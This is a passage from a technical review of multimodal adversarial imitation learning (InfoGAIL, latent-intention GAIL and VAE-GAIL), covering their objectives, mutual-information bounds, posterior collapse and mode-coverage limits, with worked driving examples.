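| Right 90% of the time, gives its guess 0.99 | 0.56 |
| Right 90% of the time, gives its guess 0.9999 | 0.11 |
| Gives every code one third | 0 |

A low value of the bound can therefore mean either that the codes are hard to tell apart or just that the predictor is poor, but a high value means, apart from sampling error, that the behaviour carries information about the code. In Chen and colleagues' digit experiment, the bound quickly rose to its maximum, $\ln 10$, or 2.30.

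### The InfoGAIL objective and algorithm

Li and colleagues added the bound to GAIL's objective. With $D$ again the probability that a pair came from the expert, InfoGAIL solves

$$\min_{\pi,Q} \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_\pi[\log(1-D(s,a))] - \lambda_1 L_I(\pi,Q) - \lambda_2 H(\pi)$$

The weight $\lambda_1$ sets how much the codes matter, and the other terms are GAIL's. The policy and the discriminator still work against each other, but updates to the policy and to the code predictor both raise $L_I$. Each round of training has five steps:

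1. Draw a batch of codes from the prior, which the user fixes in advance.
2. Roll out the policy with each code, keeping the code fixed for the whole trajectory.
3. Sample equal numbers of state-action pairs from the rollouts and the demonstrations, and update the discriminator as in GAIL.
4. Update the code predictor so that it gives more probability to the code behind each of the policy's pairs.
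5. Update the policy by trust region policy optimisation, with the reward
$$r(s,a,c) = -\log(1-D(s,a)) + \lambda_1 \log Q(c \mid s,a)$$

The predictor in steps 4 and 5 is $Q(c \mid s,a)$, although the bound above uses $Q(c \mid \tau)$. Li and colleagues made this substitution because processing whole trajectories would take too much computation, especially when the states are camera images. The result is still a lower bound on $I(c;\tau)$, since one state-action pair from a trajectory cannot contain more information about the code than the full trajectory does, but the bound can be much looser.

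Dropping the constant $H(c)$ from the reward makes no difference when all episodes have the same length. When lengths vary, it affects whether the reward favours short or long episodes, as the form of GAIL's own reward does. Since $\log Q$ is never positive, using it alone favours short episodes, whereas adding $H(c)$ at each step would favour long ones once the codes are easy to tell apart.

For their driving experiments, Li and colleagues replaced the discriminator with the critic of a Wasserstein GAN, which they expected to reduce vanishing gradients and mode collapse. The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. With a critic $f$ that gives high scores to the expert's pairs, the objective becomes

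$$\min_{\pi,Q} \max_f \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[f(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_\pi[f(s,a)] - \lambda_0\,\eta(\pi) - \lambda_1 L_I(\pi,Q) - \lambda_2 H(\pi)$$

Here $\eta(\pi)$ is the average of an optional hand-written reward, such as a penalty for collisions. After every update, the algorithm clips the critic's weights to between −0.01 and 0.01 so that its score cannot change too steeply from one pair to another. Clipping would also weaken the code predictor if it shared those weights, so InfoGAIL uses separate networks for the critic and the predictor, whereas InfoGAN's discriminator and predictor share all but their last layer. This version also trains on stored rollouts from earlier rounds and starts from a policy trained by behaviour cloning. The driving policy is a Gaussian of fixed width, which makes $H(\pi)$ constant and removes the entropy term from the problem.

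The Wasserstein distance keeps growing as the policy moves away from the expert, whereas the JS divergence stops growing once the two no longer overlap. The Wasserstein distance can therefore guide a policy that is still far from the demonstrations, though it is less useful for choosing between dropping a mode and blending modes. Suppose a left turn is −1, a right turn is +1, and the expert makes each half the time. If the policy always turns left, matching the expert means moving half its probability a distance of 2. If it always drives straight into the car ahead, matching the expert means moving all its probability a distance of 1. The Wasserstein distance is 1 in both cases, but the JS divergence is clearly larger for the policy that crashes. The critic does not receive the code either, so $L_I$ is still the only term that ties the codes to behaviour.

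### The same reward from inverse reinforcement learning

Hausman, Chebotar and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets*, arrived at the same extra reward independently. They started from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that explains the expert's behaviour and gives the learner a bonus for the entropy of its actions. Ho and Ermon had derived GAIL from the same problem. Hausman and colleagues call the code a latent intention, and they replaced the entropy bonus with a difference of two entropies:

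$$H(\pi(a \mid s)) - H(\pi(a \mid s,c))$$

The first term is the entropy of the actions when the intention is unknown, and the second is the entropy that remains once it is known. Behind the slower car, a policy that passes on a different side for each code scores $\ln 2 - 0 = 0.693$, while a policy that ignores the code scores zero, however random it is. The mutual-information term corrects a weakness of GAIL's entropy term, which also rewards jittery steering. Jitter that is the same under both codes adds equally to the two entropies and cancels out.

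The next step uses Bayes' rule in the form $\pi(a \mid s,c) = p(c \mid s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)/p(c)$. Taking logarithms and averaging gives

$$H(\pi(a \mid s,c)) = -\mathbb{E}[\log p(c \mid s,a)] + H(\pi(a \mid s)) - H(c)$$

If the first entropy has weight $\lambda_H$ and the second $\lambda_I$, the bonus becomes

$$(\lambda_H - \lambda_I)\,H(\pi(a \mid s)) + \lambda_I\,\mathbb{E}[\log p(c \mid s,a)] + \lambda_I H(c)$$

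The last term is constant. A neural network approximates $p(c \mid s,a)$, as $Q$ does in InfoGAIL, so the reward for every state-action pair includes an extra $\lambda_I \log Q(c \mid s,a)$. The ordinary entropy bonus disappears when $\lambda_I$ equals $\lambda_H$ and becomes a penalty when $\lambda_I$ is larger.

The derivation approximates $p(c \mid s)$, the denominator in Bayes' rule, by $p(c)$, which assumes that the state reveals nothing about the code. This holds while the car is still behind the other one, but not once it has reached the left lane. There the policy would drive straight on under either code, so the original difference of entropies is zero, yet the final reward is at its maximum because the lane reveals the code. The method therefore maximises a bound on the mutual information between the code and the state-action pair, as InfoGAIL does. This is arguably an improvement,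 since it rewards the lasting consequences of a choice as well as the choice itself. Hausman and colleagues also derived their objective directly from InfoGAN's bound, which does not require the assumption.

The two methods differ in other ways. Hausman and colleagues reward the policy with $\log D$, which pulls it less strongly towards neglected strategies than the $-\log(1-D)$ in Li and colleagues' basic algorithm. They steady the discriminator by adding noise to its inputs, and reduce the noise as the policy improves. Their code can also be a continuous number, so the user doesn't have to choose how many strategies to look for. Their demonstrations are shuffled state-action pairs with no record of the original order.

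### Separation without coverage

Both methods reward codes that an observer can tell apart, but that does not ensure that the policy covers all of the expert's strategies. Suppose the expert passes on the left, passes on the right and stays behind equally often. The policy has three codes and always passes on the left, leaving a gap of 1 metre under the first code, 1.5 metres under the second and 2 metres under the third. A predictor that can measure the gap identifies every code, so $L_I$ reaches its maximum of 1.10, the same as for a policy with one code for each strategy, even though two of the three strategies are missing.

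Only the adversarial part of the objective distinguishes these policies. The JS divergence from the expert is about 0.32 for the policy that always passes on the left and zero for the other. Coverage therefore still depends on the discriminator, which does not easily restore a strategy that the policy no longer produces.

Researchers in skill discovery, which trains agents to behave in varied ways without demonstrations, have found the same limit. *Exploration by Learning Diverse Skills through Successor State Measures* (2024) compares two sets of four skills that have equal mutual information, though one set explores much better. According to *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023), any mapping between codes and states can satisfy the objective, which often produces static skills that cover few states. Mutual information is the main or only source of reward in those methods,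 whereas InfoGAIL also has a discriminator that keeps the behaviour under each code close to the expert's. The criticism therefore applies to InfoGAIL's information term but only partly to the method as a whole.

The term can still help coverage indirectly. With two codes, a Gaussian policy can have two peaks per state instead of one. If the policy starts out blending two expert behaviours, the information term pushes the peaks apart and the discriminator penalises actions between the two behaviours, so each code may well settle on a different one. This is the best argument for expecting the codes to prevent collapse, and it applies early in training, while the policy still samples actions close to both behaviours.

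Once a side has become rare, the same term can hinder its recovery. *Explore, Discover and Learn* (2020) shows why, assuming that the predictor gives all codes equal probability in states it has never met. Suppose the policy has two codes, passes on the left 99% of the time, and leaves a different gap under each code. On the left, the predictor gives the correct code a probability of 1, so $\log Q$ is 0. On a rare pass on the right, it gives each code a probability of 0.5, so $\log Q$ is −0.69. With a weight of 1, which Chen and colleagues found sufficient for discrete codes in InfoGAN, this takes 0.69 off the advantage that the discriminator gives to the right side. Under Hausman and colleagues' $\log D$ reward, the advantage shrinks from 1.07 to 0.38, and a weight above about 1.6 would cancel it however rare the right side became. Under $-\log(1-D)$, it falls only from 3.52 to 2.83. A real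 network may give the codes unequal probabilities in unfamiliar states, so the effect could be smaller or even reversed.

Srivastava, Russell and colleagues (2017), in *VEEGAN*, trace a related weakness to the predictor's training data. If the generator has lost a mode, a predictor trained only on generated samples has no defined behaviour on that mode. Their GAN also trains the predictor on real data, so that it maps the whole data set onto the distribution of the generator's inputs. If the generator has lost a mode, its samples then map to only part of that distribution, so the predictor cannot recover the inputs, and the resulting error gives the generator a signal to correct itself. They observe that InfoGAN does not train its predictor on real data and suggest that this may be why it needs the same stabilising tricks as ordinary GANs. InfoGAIL also lacks this training, because step 4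 uses only the policy's own pairs.

A good prediction score is therefore weak evidence of mode recovery. Hausman and colleagues treat a high or rising prediction error as a sign that the policy has collapsed to a single mode. A policy that ignores its code does produce a high error, but the error would be zero for the policy with three different gaps on the left.

### What the code predictor sees

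The predictor may also tell codes apart by differences too small to count as separate driving strategies. *Language Guided Skill Discovery* (2024) points out that neural networks easily detect tiny numerical differences, so skills trained on mutual information often differ only slightly. InfoGAIL's predictor receives the action, so the policy could easily mark code 1 by steering a fraction of a degree further left. The discriminator would penalise this only if the steering fell outside the expert's usual range.

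*Variational Option Discovery Algorithms* (2018) closes this loophole by giving the predictor only 11 equally spaced observations from the whole trajectory and no actions, so rapid jitter has little effect. *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies* (2026), which uses a mutual-information reward to stop generative policies collapsing during reinforcement learning, also measures information about the visited states, so differences between actions count only if they affect those states. Other skill-discovery methods reward the distance between behaviours, which can keep growing after the codes are perfectly distinguishable, but these methods depend on a good choice of distance measure. InfoGAIL's Wasserstein critic does not reward distance between behaviours, because it measures the distance between policy and expert and leaves the information term unchanged.

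Predicting the code from single state-action pairs works poorly where strategies share states. Suppose a pass takes ten steps, and passes on either side look the same for the first six. Even if each code always produces its own side, the predictor can only guess during those six steps. Counting all steps equally, it is right for 70% of the pairs, and the bound is 0.4 × 0.693 = 0.28. A predictor that read the whole trajectory would always be right, and the bound would be 0.693.

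This also affects which differences in behaviour the codes represent. If the expert approaches either fast or slowly, and the speed remains visible for all ten steps, codes for fast and slow score the full 0.693, while codes for left and right score 0.28. The single-pair version therefore favours the difference that lasts longest, which may not be the important one.

A deeper problem is that a policy can achieve the best possible value of both the adversarial and the information terms without reproducing either expert's behaviour. On the road whose two lanes merge onto a bridge and divide again, one expert always keeps left and the other always keeps right. A policy that goes left and then right under code 1, and right and then left under code 2, switches sides on every trajectory, which neither expert ever does. Yet on average it makes each turn exactly as often as the experts, so the best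 discriminator outputs one half everywhere. The code can also be inferred with certainty from any state-action pair, since a left turn before the bridge or a right turn after it can only come from code 1.

In their driving experiments, Li and colleagues saw similar switching by GAIL. They attribute it to the pairwise discriminator and say that discrete codes can alleviate it by forcing the policy to learn separate trajectories. The codes rule out a policy that chooses at random at each fork, but they do not determine which choice at the first fork goes with which choice at the second. A predictor that takes whole trajectories as input would not help, because it can identify the two switching trajectories just as easily.

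### The number and numbering of the codes

Exchanging codes 1 and 2 in both the policy and the predictor leaves the objective unchanged. Three codes can be assigned to three behaviours in six equivalent ways, and the assignment can differ between training runs, so Li and colleagues matched the colours in their plots to the expert's by hand. The arbitrary assignment does not harm the behaviour, but someone has to watch the rollouts to find out which code produces passing on the left.

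The number of codes matters more. As Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note, the user of InfoGAIL has to specify how many modes there are. With two codes for three strategies, the policy could pass on the left under code 1 and randomly either pass on the right or stay behind under code 2. The information term would still be at its maximum of $\ln 2$, so it would not show that a code was missing. A single-peaked policy might blend the two strategies that share code 2.

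With too many codes, the term rewards differences that the expert may not have intended. For example, if there are three codes for two strategies, codes 2 and 3 might both pass on the right. If they do so in the same way, the mutual information is 0.64, and making them distinguishable raises it to 1.10. Hausman and colleagues found this effect when they gave a simulated arm two codes but only one target. The arm took a different path to the target for each code, although the demonstrations all reached it in one consistent way.

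A continuous code removes the need to choose a number of categories, but its mutual information with behaviour has no upper bound. Finer distinctions in behaviour can always increase the term by revealing the code more precisely. InfoGAN typically gives continuous codes a smaller weight to keep the term on the same scale as the rest of the objective.

### What unlabelled demonstrations can determine

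A theorem in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) puts a more general limit on what codes can come to mean. It applies to models that generate data from several hidden factors. A representation is disentangled if a change in one factor changes only one part of the representation. The theorem shows that if there are at least two independent, continuous factors, infinitely many one-to-one transformations mix every factor with every other and still leave the factors' joint distribution unchanged.

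For example, suppose one number sets a driver's speed and another sets the gap left when passing, both drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives two new numbers that are also independent and standard normal, but each affects both speed and gap. A policy that undoes the rotation before acting produces exactly the same trajectories, so no amount of unlabelled data can show which pair is the right one.

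Disentangling can still succeed despite the theorem. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) explains that a model may happen to favour the right solution, depending on whether its built-in preferences, called inductive biases, suit the data. To test this in practice, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images. Random seeds and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers could not pick out the good models without labels. The longer study by Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), came to the same conclusion with over 14,000 models and eight data sets.

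The theorem applies directly to imitation with several continuous codes. Even there, it is more a problem for the meaning of each code than for coverage, since a policy with rotated codes can still produce every behaviour. It does not apply to InfoGAIL's usual code, a single discrete variable, because the only one-to-one transformations of such a code renumber its values.

Discrete codes have their own ambiguity, however. Suppose the expert drives fast or slowly and passes on the left or right, with all four combinations equally common, and the policy has two codes. The codes can divide the combinations by speed, by side, or by grouping fast-left with slow-right and fast-right with slow-left. The policy can match the expert perfectly under any of these divisions, and all three give the maximum mutual information if the predictor reads whole trajectories, so the objective does not determine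 which one corresponds to the expert's strategies.

Stronger assumptions can remove some of these ambiguities. *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (2022) proves that unlabelled data can identify the latent variables, up to simple transformations, when they come from a mixture of bell curves and the network that turns them into data is piecewise affine, as many standard networks are. *TRAIL-IRL* (Zhu, Fang and Zheng, 2026) proves a more direct result for recorded behaviour. It assumes that each trajectory comes from one of a finite number of policies, and that under each policy an action's probability grows exponentially with its expected long-run reward. The distribution of sufficiently long trajectories then determines the number of policies, the share of trajectories from each, and the policies themselves, except for the numbering.

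A long trajectory shows how its policy behaves in each state, which makes it clear which choices belong together. The theorem requires a known environment with finitely many states, each reachable from every other. For two policies on the 80-cell grid used in the simulations, 319 steps are enough. In practice, adding more ten-step trajectories to the training data hardly improved the assignment of trajectories to policies, but using longer trajectories did. With 300 trajectories of 1,000 steps each, a standard statistical criterion selected the correct number of classes in at least 90% of runs.

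A recording of a single pass, lasting a few seconds, is much further from these conditions than a long drive in which the same person passes many cars. InfoGAIL also uses less of the information in the recordings than Zhu and colleagues do. They fit the probability of each whole trajectory, so a policy that switched lanes at the bridge would fit badly because no demonstration switches lanes there. InfoGAIL's discriminator compares individual state-action pairs, and its predictor never trains on demonstrations.

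## How VAE-GAIL takes its codes from the demonstrations

InfoGAIL draws its codes at random and doesn't infer which code each demonstration belongs to. If its policy stops passing on the right, no code produces that behavior any longer. Wang and colleagues instead compute the codes from the demonstrations. Their method, which Vahabpour and colleagues call VAE-GAIL, first trains a variational autoencoder (VAE). The VAE compresses each demonstration into a code and learns a policy that reproduces the demonstration from that code. GAIL then improves the policy, using a discriminator that also receives the code.

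### Variational autoencoders

A VAE has two networks. The encoder $q(c \mid x)$ takes a data point $x$, such as a picture or a demonstration, and outputs a distribution over codes, usually a normal distribution with its own mean and width in each dimension. The decoder $p(x \mid c)$ takes a code and outputs a distribution over data points. The prior over codes, $p(c)$, is fixed and is usually a standard normal distribution.

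Ideally, training would maximise $\log p(x)$, the log-probability of the data averaged over all possible codes. That average is too hard to compute, so a VAE maximises a lower bound:

$$\log p(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q(c \mid x)}[\log p(x \mid c)] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(c \mid x)\,\|\,p(c)\big)$$

The reconstruction term, on the left, is high if the decoder gives $x$ a high probability when it receives a code drawn from the encoder's output for $x$. The KL term penalizes the encoder's output for moving away from the prior. *Deep Generative Models for Offline Policy Learning*, a survey by Chen, Ganguly and colleagues (2024), explains that this term is needed because new data will be generated from codes drawn from the prior. As in InfoGAIL's bound, the gap is a KL divergence, here from the encoder's output to the true posterior $p(c \mid x)$.

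A VAE computes each sampled code as $c = \mu(x) + \sigma(x)\,\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise. Gradients can then pass from the decoder through $\mu$ and $\sigma$ into the encoder, so both networks can be trained together. When the encoder's distribution is a Gaussian with independent components and the prior is standard normal, the KL term is exactly $\tfrac12\sum_i(\mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2 - 1 - \ln\sigma_i^2)$.

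Suppose the code is a single number, and the encoder gives left passes a mean of −1 and right passes a mean of +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. The KL term is then 1.63 nats per demonstration. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* uses an identity that splits this term into the information the code carries and the mismatch between the prior and the encoder's distribution averaged over demonstrations. If left and right passes are equally common, the information is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, and the mismatch is the other 0.94.

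### The networks in VAE-GAIL

VAE-GAIL's encoder is a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that processes the demonstration's states forwards and backwards. It averages its outputs over the demonstration and turns the average into the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian. The codes have 20 dimensions for a simulated walker and 30 for a robot arm and a humanoid.

There are two decoders. The action decoder is a policy $\pi_\alpha(a \mid s,c)$ that outputs a Gaussian over actions. The state decoder $p_w(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,c)$ predicts the next state. For a demonstration $\tau$, training minimises

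$$-\mathbb{E}_{q(c \mid \tau)}\Big[\sum_t \log\pi_\alpha(a_t \mid s_t,c) + \log p_w(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,c)\Big] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(c \mid \tau)\,\|\,p(c)\big)$$

The action part is behaviour cloning with the code as an extra input. It maximises likelihood, so it is mode-covering, like forward KL. Wang and colleagues combined a VAE with GAIL because, in their view, VAEs keep the variety of the demonstrations but produce brittle policies, while adversarial training produces robust policies but loses variety.

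The state decoder is based on WaveNet, a model for generating audio. It is autoregressive, so it predicts the components of the next state one at a time, each from those before it. It can learn how a walker's joint angles, for example, depend on one another, so the code does not need to contain that information.

An autoregressive decoder in a VAE may learn to ignore the code. Chen, Kingma and colleagues (2016) showed in *Variational Lossy Autoencoder* that if a decoder can model the data without the code, the best solution usually ignores the code, even with perfect optimisation. The training objective penalises using the code whenever the encoder differs from the true posterior, and ignoring the code avoids this penalty. They advise building a decoder that cannot model on its own whatever the code is supposed to hold.

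VAE-GAIL's decoders meet this condition in one important respect, since they receive only the current state, not the history. In the bridge example, the decoders can get information about which lane the car came from only through the code, so the VAE's objective encourages the code to record that a driver who kept left before the bridge also keeps left after it. Neither GAIL's objective nor InfoGAIL's encourages this.

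### Posterior collapse

VAEs are prone to posterior collapse, a failure unrelated to adversarial training in which the encoder outputs the prior for every input and the decoder ignores the code. *Characterizing and Avoiding Problematic Global Optima of Variational Autoencoders* (2020) shows that this can be a global optimum of the VAE objective, and notes that a collapsed model may still generate samples from the data distribution, so a good likelihood does not rule out collapse. *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (2019) adds that, partway through training, the encoder may output the prior while the decoder still uses the code, or the decoder may ignore the code while the encoder's output still differs from the prior.

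Whether a code improves the VAE objective depends on the decoder. A policy that could put a peak on each side would gain at most 0.69 nats of log-likelihood from knowing the side, and a code that identifies the side adds a KL penalty of at least that much. A Gaussian policy can gain more because it has only one peak. With turns of −1 and +1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, a Gaussian policy that ignores the code centres on 0 and loses 12.5 nats, far more than the code's KL penalty of 1.63 nats. With a standard deviation of 1, it loses only 0.5 nats, which is less than the penalty, so the same code no longer improves the objective.

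*Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives a general threshold for Gaussian decoders. Collapse occurs when the decoder's variance exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix, which is the variance along the direction in which the data vary most. On synthetic data, the KL term of the trained VAEs fell to zero at the predicted point. For turns of −1 and +1, the threshold is 1. VAE-GAIL's action decoder learns its own variance, and if it ignores the code, the variance that best fits both turns is also exactly 1, so a badly initialized run could perhaps stall there.

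A common remedy is to multiply the KL term by a weight $\beta$ below 1. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* proves that a code must carry at least $\ln K$ nats to recover $K$ equally common strategies without error. If the policy may produce the wrong strategy 10% of the time, the minimum is 0.37 nats for two strategies and 1.31 for six. The information in the code is at most a constant divided by $\beta$, so if the weight is too large, the code can't distinguish the strategies. A small weight preserves the distinction but lets the codes drift away from the prior. *λ-VAE* (2026) lists other remedies, including more flexible encoder distributions and a penalty on the encoder's average output instead of on each output separately. It also observes that collapse can be partial.

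This problem still arises in robotics. *The Latent That Never Was* (2026) examines ACT, a behaviour-cloning policy that predicts short chunks of actions and has a 32-dimensional code meant to capture differences between human demonstrators. ACT can learn to predict the actions without the code. Its encoder also needs the upcoming actions, which are unavailable at deployment, so ACT sets the code to zero there. Whatever the encoder has learned, the deployed policy has only one response to each observation. Because ACT minimises absolute error, that response tends towards the median of the demonstrated actions. If 70% of drivers turn left, the median is a full left turn, and the right turns disappear without causing a crash that would reveal their absence.

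If VAE-GAIL's encoder collapsed, its codes would be noise, and the adversarial stage would have the same problem as plain GAIL.

### The adversarial stage

The cloned policy $\pi_\alpha$ suffers from behaviour cloning's accumulating errors, which the adversarial stage is meant to correct. This stage leaves the encoder unchanged and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a batch of demonstrations at random, encode each one, and draw a code from the encoder's output.
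2. Run the policy once with each code.
3. Update the policy by trust region policy optimisation with the reward $-\log(1-D(s,a \mid c))$, capped at an upper limit.
4. Update the discriminator to raise $D$ on the pairs of each demonstration and lower it on the pairs of the matching rollout, with the same code as input for both.

Training took 30,000 rounds for the walker and 100,000 for the humanoid, with ten discriminator updates in each. The objective is

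$$\min_\pi \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_E}\,\mathbb{E}_{c \sim q(\cdot \mid \tau)}\Big[\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log D(s_t,a_t \mid c) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi(\cdot \mid c)}\big[\log(1-D(s,a \mid c))\big]\Big]$$

where $T$ is the length of the demonstration. There is no code predictor and no mutual-information term. As in *Situated GAIL*, the discriminator judges behaviour in the light of a label, but here the encoder supplies the label and nobody has to annotate the demonstrations.

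The policy does not start from scratch. Wang and colleagues considered copying the weights of $\pi_\alpha$ into the new policy, but they expected the noise that reinforcement learning adds for exploration to make it perform badly at first. They froze $\pi_\alpha$ and trained a correction to it:

$$\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s,c) = \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\alpha(s,c) + \mu_\theta(s,c),\; \sigma_\theta(s,c)\big)$$

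Here $\mu_\alpha$ is the mean action of the frozen policy, and training changes only $\mu_\theta$ and $\sigma_\theta$. If the frozen policy steers 0.7 to the right where the demonstration steers 1, $\mu_\theta$ only has to add the missing 0.3.

This design probably matters for coverage as well as speed. If the frozen policy already goes right when given the appropriate code, it attempts that pass from the first round, so reinforcement learning can reward it. Later training could still remove this behaviour, because the correction has no limit. For example, a $\mu_\theta$ of −2 would turn a right turn of +1 into a left turn of −1. SAIL, another combination described by Chen, Ganguly and colleagues, keeps pulling the GAIL policy back towards a VAE policy by penalising it for departing from that policy.

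### One divergence for each code

To justify the objective, Wang and colleagues analyse a simpler GAN that generates single samples $x$ instead of trajectories. Its value is

$$V = \int p(x)\int q(c \mid x)\Big[\log D(x \mid c) + \int G(\hat x \mid c)\log(1-D(\hat x \mid c))\,d\hat x\Big]dc\,dx$$

where $G(\cdot \mid c)$ is the generator's distribution under code $c$. Their lemma assumes that the encoder is the true posterior, $q(c \mid x) = p(x \mid c)\,p(c)/p(x)$. Then $p(x)\,q(c \mid x)$ equals $p(c)\,p(x \mid c)$, so drawing a data point and encoding it is the same as drawing a code from the prior and then a data point that belongs to it. The integral separates into one ordinary GAN problem per code, and with the best discriminator the generator minimises

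$$2\int p(c)\;\mathrm{JS}\big(p(\cdot \mid c)\,\|\,G(\cdot \mid c)\big)\,dc - \log 4$$

If steering angles come from an equal mixture of two Gaussians, centred on −1 and +1, a generator limited to a single Gaussian cannot match the mixture and has to blend the two modes or drop one. If a code identifies the component, the target under each code is a single Gaussian, which the generator can match exactly. Both divergences can then reach zero, so there is no need to choose between mode-seeking and mode-covering.

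The new objective also penalizes a lost strategy more. Suppose the expert passes on the left and right equally often, but the learned policy always passes on the left. The JS divergence is 0.216 in plain GAIL. With a code for each side, it is zero under the left code and 0.693 under the right code, an average of 0.347. If the expert passes on the right only one time in ten, the divergence rises from 0.036 to 0.069, so losing a rare strategy still adds little to the total.

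Training should also be steadier, without plain GAIL's swings between left and right. Under the code for passing on the right, always passing on the right is correct, so overshooting in that direction does no harm. This supports Wang and colleagues' claim that policy gradients will not collapse onto one behaviour when each code has its own reward function. The claim assumes that the policy responds to the code.

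### When the encoder is wrong

Real encoders only approximate the posterior, but a version of the lemma holds for any encoder. The product $p(x)\,q(c \mid x)$ can be written as $q(c)\,r(x \mid c)$, where $q(c)$ is the encoder's average output over the data, called the aggregate posterior, and $r(x \mid c)$ is the distribution of the data points that receive code $c$. The same steps then give an average of JS divergences weighted by $q(c)$, with $r(\cdot \mid c)$ as the target. The problem therefore still separates by code, although a poor encoder changes which demonstrations share a code.

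Whether VAE-GAIL avoids mode collapse then depends on the other assumption, that the code removes most of the ambiguity. Suppose the expert passes on the left, passes on the right and stays behind equally often, and the encoder gives the last two the same code. The target then has two modes under that code, and a single-peaked policy may blend them or drop one. A policy that always passes on the right under that code would add only 0.144 to the average divergence. Using every demonstration does not help, because those that stay behind produce the same code as those that pass on the right, and the discriminator accepts either behaviour. The adversarial stage cannot fix the shared code because it never updates the encoder.

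Occasional errors do much less harm. If the encoder gives one pass in ten the code for the opposite side, each code's target is a 90–10 mixture of the two sides. A policy that drops the minority side under both codes still passes on the left with one code and on the right with the other.

The lemma also leaves out time, whereas VAE-GAIL's discriminator compares single state-action pairs. This is less of a problem than in InfoGAIL. At the bridge, a policy that switched from left to right under the left driver's code would make a turn that no demonstration with that code contains, and the discriminator could detect it. The drawback is that the discriminator has few examples for each code. With 20 or 30 dimensions and a narrow encoder, a code may be practically unique to one demonstration, and Wang and colleagues describe each reward function as tailored to a different trajectory. The discriminator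 then has to generalise from similar codes, and the theory doesn't guarantee that it will.

Vahabpour and colleagues object to the encoder because it requires designing a recurrent network and training it separately from the adversarial stage. They also object that VAEs are mainly suited to continuous codes, while strategies such as left and right are discrete. Their method drops the encoder and searches for the code that best reproduces each demonstration.

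### Encoded codes and sampled codes

To make the policy cover all the expert's strategies, methods like InfoGAIL rely on the discriminator, while methods like VAE-GAIL use codes taken from the demonstrations. InfoGAIL's information term does not ensure coverage, because a policy can satisfy it by always passing on the left with three different gaps. In VAE-GAIL, every demonstration of a pass on the right produces a code under which passing on the left earns little reward. Each strategy therefore comes up in training as often as it does in the demonstrations, whatever the policy currently does. Chen, Ganguly and colleagues mention a method by Peng and colleagues (2022) that lies between the two, using InfoGAIL's predictor and policy as the encoder and decoder of a VAE.

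Taking codes from demonstrations is a weakness of VAE-GAIL when there is no demonstration to encode. Its policy has trained only on codes from the encoder, and codes drawn from the prior may be different. *Demystifying Variational Diffusion Models* (2024) describes the hole problem, a mismatch between the prior and the aggregate posterior in which some codes are likely under the prior but the encoder hardly ever produces them. The decoder may handle such codes badly. In the example with codes near −1 and +1, 38% of draws from a standard normal prior fall between −0.5 and +0.5, which is at least 2.5 of a group's standard deviations from the center of either group.

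The policy's response to such a code depends on how it interpolates. When Wang and colleagues mixed the codes of two reaching movements, the robot arm reached for a point in between, which is a sensible result. But a driving policy that interpolated the same way between passing a slower car on the left and passing it on the right would steer toward that car.

Image models give an idea of the size of the effect. In *Learning Energy-based Variational Latent Prior for VAEs*, Dutta, Amballa and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary VAE and then fitted a more flexible prior to its encoder's output. On pictures of faces, the FID, which measures the distance between generated and real images, was 39.0 with the fitted prior and 48.7 for a standard VAE.

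InfoGAIL does not have this problem, because its policy trains on codes from the same prior that users draw from later. VAE-GAIL users can avoid it simply by keeping the demonstrations, picking one at random and encoding it, as in training. This also reproduces the frequencies of the expert's behaviors, to the extent that the policy follows its codes, but it bases each new trajectory on a recorded one.

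Wang and colleagues tested imitation using codes encoded from demonstrations, including some from outside the training set. This test measures how closely the policy reproduces a particular demonstrated behaviour. It can show whether the policy can produce each strategy when given a suitable code, but a policy could pass it and still drive into the slower car when given a random code. Vahabpour and colleagues also encoded expert trajectories for VAE-GAIL in their tests with continuous codes, while InfoGAIL, which has no encoder, had to use random codes in the reaching task.

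## What the inventors' own experiments showed

In their 2025 survey, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis still present InfoGAIL as the solution to GAIL's mode collapse. *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (2025) likewise lists the loss of varied behaviour as a failure of adversarial imitation and latent codes as a way to counter it. Latent codes have this reputation because of three 2017 papers, by Li and colleagues (InfoGAIL), Hausman and colleagues (latent intentions) and Wang and colleagues (VAE-GAIL). Each group compared its method with GAIL, behaviour cloning or a reduced version of the same method, but none compared it with the other two groups' methods.

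### InfoGAIL on three circles

Li and colleagues began with an agent that moves across a plane at constant speed and chooses only its direction. It observes its current position and the four before it. The demonstrations come from three experts who act partly at random. Each expert traces its own roughly circular path, and the data do not show which expert produced each demonstration. Li and colleagues trained behaviour cloning, GAIL and InfoGAIL with the same network. All three policies received a code with three equally likely values, but only InfoGAIL had the mutual-information term.

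Li and colleagues plotted the trajectories, coloured by code. The cloned policy drifted away from the experts' paths as its errors accumulated. GAIL drew circles but did not separate the three kinds, and they describe it as trying to learn an average policy, which would be blending. InfoGAIL followed a different expert under each code. The GAIL policy also took a code as input, so the comparison supports the argument that a code has no effect unless training rewards its use.

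The task suits the method well. There are exactly as many codes as experts, and the five successive positions in each state show where the agent is and how sharply its path bends, so a predictor can probably recognise the path from a single state-action pair. Li and colleagues judged the outcome by eye and reported no score.

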